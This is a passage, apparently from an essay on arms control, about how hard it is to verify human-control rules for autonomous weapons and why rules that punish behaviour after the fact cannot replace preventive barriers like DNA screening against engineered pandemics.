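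Effects can also be hard to interpret. Investigators can see that a drone hit a bus, but the wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. Inspectors checking compliance with a rule that requires human control could then need access to the weapon's software, the kind of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe wanted to avoid. Bans on particular targets are easier to check because the damage shows what was hit.

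Rules about behaviour let states respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power grid, since engineers can restore the supply and governments can punish an attacker they identify. It is not tolerable for an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions of people before anyone knew who had started it, and a group willing to release such a virus would be unlikely to fear punishment. These rules therefore cannot replace barriers like DNA screening, which can stop an attack before it begins.
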